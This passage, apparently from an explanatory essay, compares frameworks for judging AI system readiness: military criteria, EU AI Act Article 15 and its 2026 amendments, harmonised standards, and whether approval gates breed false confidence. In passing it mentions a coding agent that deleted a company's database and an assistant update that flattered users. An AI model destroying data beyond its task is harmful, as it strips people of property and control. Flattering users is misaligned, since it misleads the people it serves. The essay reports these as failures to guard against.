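Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the US National Intelligence University, propose five criteria for military systems: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Alignment means the system's behaviour matches its commanders' intentions and the rules of engagement. Justified confidence requires test evidence from many scenarios, including attempts to make the system fail. Governance covers oversight, accountability and a way to switch the system off.

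A system normally has to reach an acceptable minimum on every criterion, so good test results cannot make up for untrained operators. A drone whose vision system was trained only on summer images would score poorly on data readiness for winter operations. Human readiness depends on calibrated trust, meaning that operators know how the system fails and can use it without following it blindly or ignoring it. The eye-tracking studies of pilots could provide some evidence of this.

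Browne and Bailey recommend an independent assessment team because developers tend to be optimistic. However, they set no pass marks and report no trial of the framework on a real system. They argue that it is feasible because the military already has tools such as simulators and training exercises. They would also sometimes let a system with a known shortfall into service when the need was urgent. That may be sensible in a war, but it means the minimum standard can be lowered under pressure.

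A readiness level is informative only alongside a stated task and conditions, like the operational design domain of a robotaxi. A drone that is ready for summer but not for winter has no single level, and the inspection system was ready for metal before it was ready for brain tissue. Lavin and colleagues partly provide for this by tying the later levels to particular uses, but people who hear only "level 8" won't know which use it refers to.

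People's judgements of society's readiness for AI offer a loose parallel. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2026), in *Ready for What?*, asked 982 people to rate 17 challenges involving AI and robotics from 1 to 5. When someone rated a challenge one point more complex than they usually did, they rated the community's readiness for it about 0.21 points lower. But people who generally rated challenges more complex did not consistently report lower readiness, so comparing people's averages would have hidden the pattern. The survey measured opinions about communities, not the performance of any system, so it supports the objection only by analogy.

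### What Article 15 requires

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for the finished system rather than prescribing stages of development. *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

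High-risk systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. They must resist attackers who try to corrupt the training data or craft inputs that cause mistakes.

Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, or through other means. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, argues that an untested fallback is only an assumption. Cruise's cars had a fallback, which was to pull over, but this made the Market Street accident worse. A useful test therefore has to include situations where the fallback itself might be dangerous.

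If a system continues to learn after release, its provider must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect the data the system later learns from. The newsletter's example is a recruitment tool that gets results only for the candidates it advanced. Suppose the tool estimates that 20% of applicants from a certain college would do well, when the true figure is 60%. It rejects all of them, so it never receives evidence of its mistake. If the employer hired 20 of them anyway, about 12 would do well. If the 20% estimate were right, a result that good would happen only about once in 10,000 times, so even this small sample would expose the error.

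The metal inspector is a harder case. Its users could skew its data by choosing which images to submit, but its developers might retrain it only occasionally, so it is unclear whether the system "continues to learn". According to appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, the Act does not clearly define the three terms in the article's title. An academic paper summarized in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* finds similar problems with "consistent" and "lifecycle", and with the Act's treatment of feedback loops.

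Whether a system meets the requirement can depend on which meaning of consistency is used. Suppose a recruitment tool is right about 80% of applicants every month, but often gives a different answer when someone submits the same application twice. Its provider could reasonably claim to meet the requirement if consistency means stable accuracy over time, but not if it means outcome consistency as the Princeton group measures it.

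### Which systems it covers

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, which fall into two main groups. The first is standalone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database generally wouldn't belong to either group.

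In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the second group and postponed the rules for both. AI in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component. Under the new definition, it is one if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only improves convenience or checks quality unrelated to safety has no safety function. The provider's stated purpose therefore matters a good deal, but it cannot exempt software whose failure would be dangerous.

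Machinery now follows a separate route. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028. The Commission can also limit Article 15 and other requirements for products whose own safety laws provide at least equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify these products.

### Standards and dates

Providers can show conformity by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to a standard, a system that meets the standard is presumed to conform. The Commission notes in its request for the standards that this presumption applies only to the legal requirements the standard covers.

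Some systems also need an assessment by a designated outside body. Among standalone systems, this requirement currently applies only to biometric ones, so a provider of recruitment software assesses its own product.

The European Commission has requested standards on subjects including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. The first standard to appear in support of the Act concerns quality management rather than any of these three, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) by CEN-CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for the standards. In the table, "pr" marks a draft. The dates for EN 18286 come from Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, and the entries for the first two drafts from a September 2026 list by Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) is the cybersecurity draft itself.

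| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026, applicable as a harmonised standard from 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development in September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework, part 1 | In development in September 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent to members for comment in May 2026 |

According to EVS, the Estonian standards body, EN 18286 mainly helps providers meet Article 17, which concerns how they organize their work. It does not specify how robust a product has to be. None of the major published standards on the Luxembourg list covers accuracy or robustness, so providers apparently still lack a presumption of conformity for the core of Article 15.

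The EU postponed the rules partly because the standards were late, as were guidance and national authorities. Under the July regulation, the requirements apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later. The resilience requirement itself is unchanged in the August 2026 text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

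The standards bodies are also trying to work faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets a draft skip its final vote if members support it at the comment stage. The committee then considers their comments for the next version. Providers may get a standard sooner, but its first edition could contain a weakness that someone has already pointed out.

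### Who decides, on what evidence, and for how long

Under Lavin and colleagues' method, the people who approve a system work for the organization building it or for its partners. They know the system well, but they may share the team's wish to release it. Article 15 is legally binding, and national authorities supervise compliance, although many providers still make the first assessment themselves.

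The committee that writes the standards will also largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice. The European Ombudsman has examined a complaint about the standards process. The complainant had asked the Commission about transparency and the range of experts on the committee.

The readiness levels specify which kinds of evidence a team must produce at each stage. A reviewer at level 8 can ask for the results of the silent trial and easily see if any are missing. Article 15 specifies the outcome and lets the provider choose the tests, at least until there are standards for them. This suits a law that covers both exam-marking software and medical devices, but it makes compliance harder to check. Neither approach sets a minimum score. A team could use the Princeton metrics as evidence for either, but someone would still have to decide how consistent a system must be.

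The readiness levels and the EU rules differ most on updates. Under the readiness levels, any changed component of a deployed system goes back to level 7 or earlier, even if the change is small. The EU's transitional rule is looser, because a provider that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Any significant design change after that date makes the full rules apply.

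This spares providers from reassessing every existing product at once, but it also gives them a reason to keep an old design or release a new one just before the deadline. A similar rule could have encouraged a company to delay an improvement like Epic's second sepsis model. The rule also does not account for changes outside the system, such as the arrival of Covid-19 patients.

Providers of systems under the full rules must monitor performance after release. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Change plans approved in advance, like those the FDA authorizes for medical software, are a compromise.

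### Whether gates create false confidence

Critics of approval gates can argue that people check a system less carefully once someone has declared it ready. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 new systems have a serious fault. Without a gate, wary users notice half of these faults before they do harm. With a gate, users trust the approval and notice only one fault in ten.

| | Faulty systems in use | Share of faults users miss | Systems that do harm |
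|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Gate that stops 70% of faulty systems | 6 | 90% | 5.4 |
| Gate that stops 30% of faulty systems | 14 | 90% | 12.6 |

The strict gate nearly halves the harm even though users relax, while the weak one increases it. With these numbers, a gate has to stop at least 44% of faulty systems to do more good than harm. Nobody knows what percentage the readiness levels or Article 15 stop in practice. The percentage can be very low for a fault that nobody thought to test for, such as the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

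Defenders reply that a gate also produces information, which can make users more careful where it matters. Lavin and colleagues compare their method to "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot". Browne and Bailey concede that formal oversight can become box-checking and ask for concrete indicators, such as certification by an independent test organization. They also want commanders to receive a record of remaining weaknesses. For example, a unit that knows its target-recognition system has not passed tests at dusk can avoid using it at dusk.

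This reply is persuasive only if the information reaches the people who use the system and affects what they do. A full TRL Card is an internal document, so a customer may never see it. Article 15 does better by requiring accuracy figures in the instructions. But a warning may not be enough, as Virk and Liu found with business users. When a provider knows of a limit, it can build that limit into the product. For example, a metal inspection system could withhold its verdict at a new site until someone has checked its error rates there.
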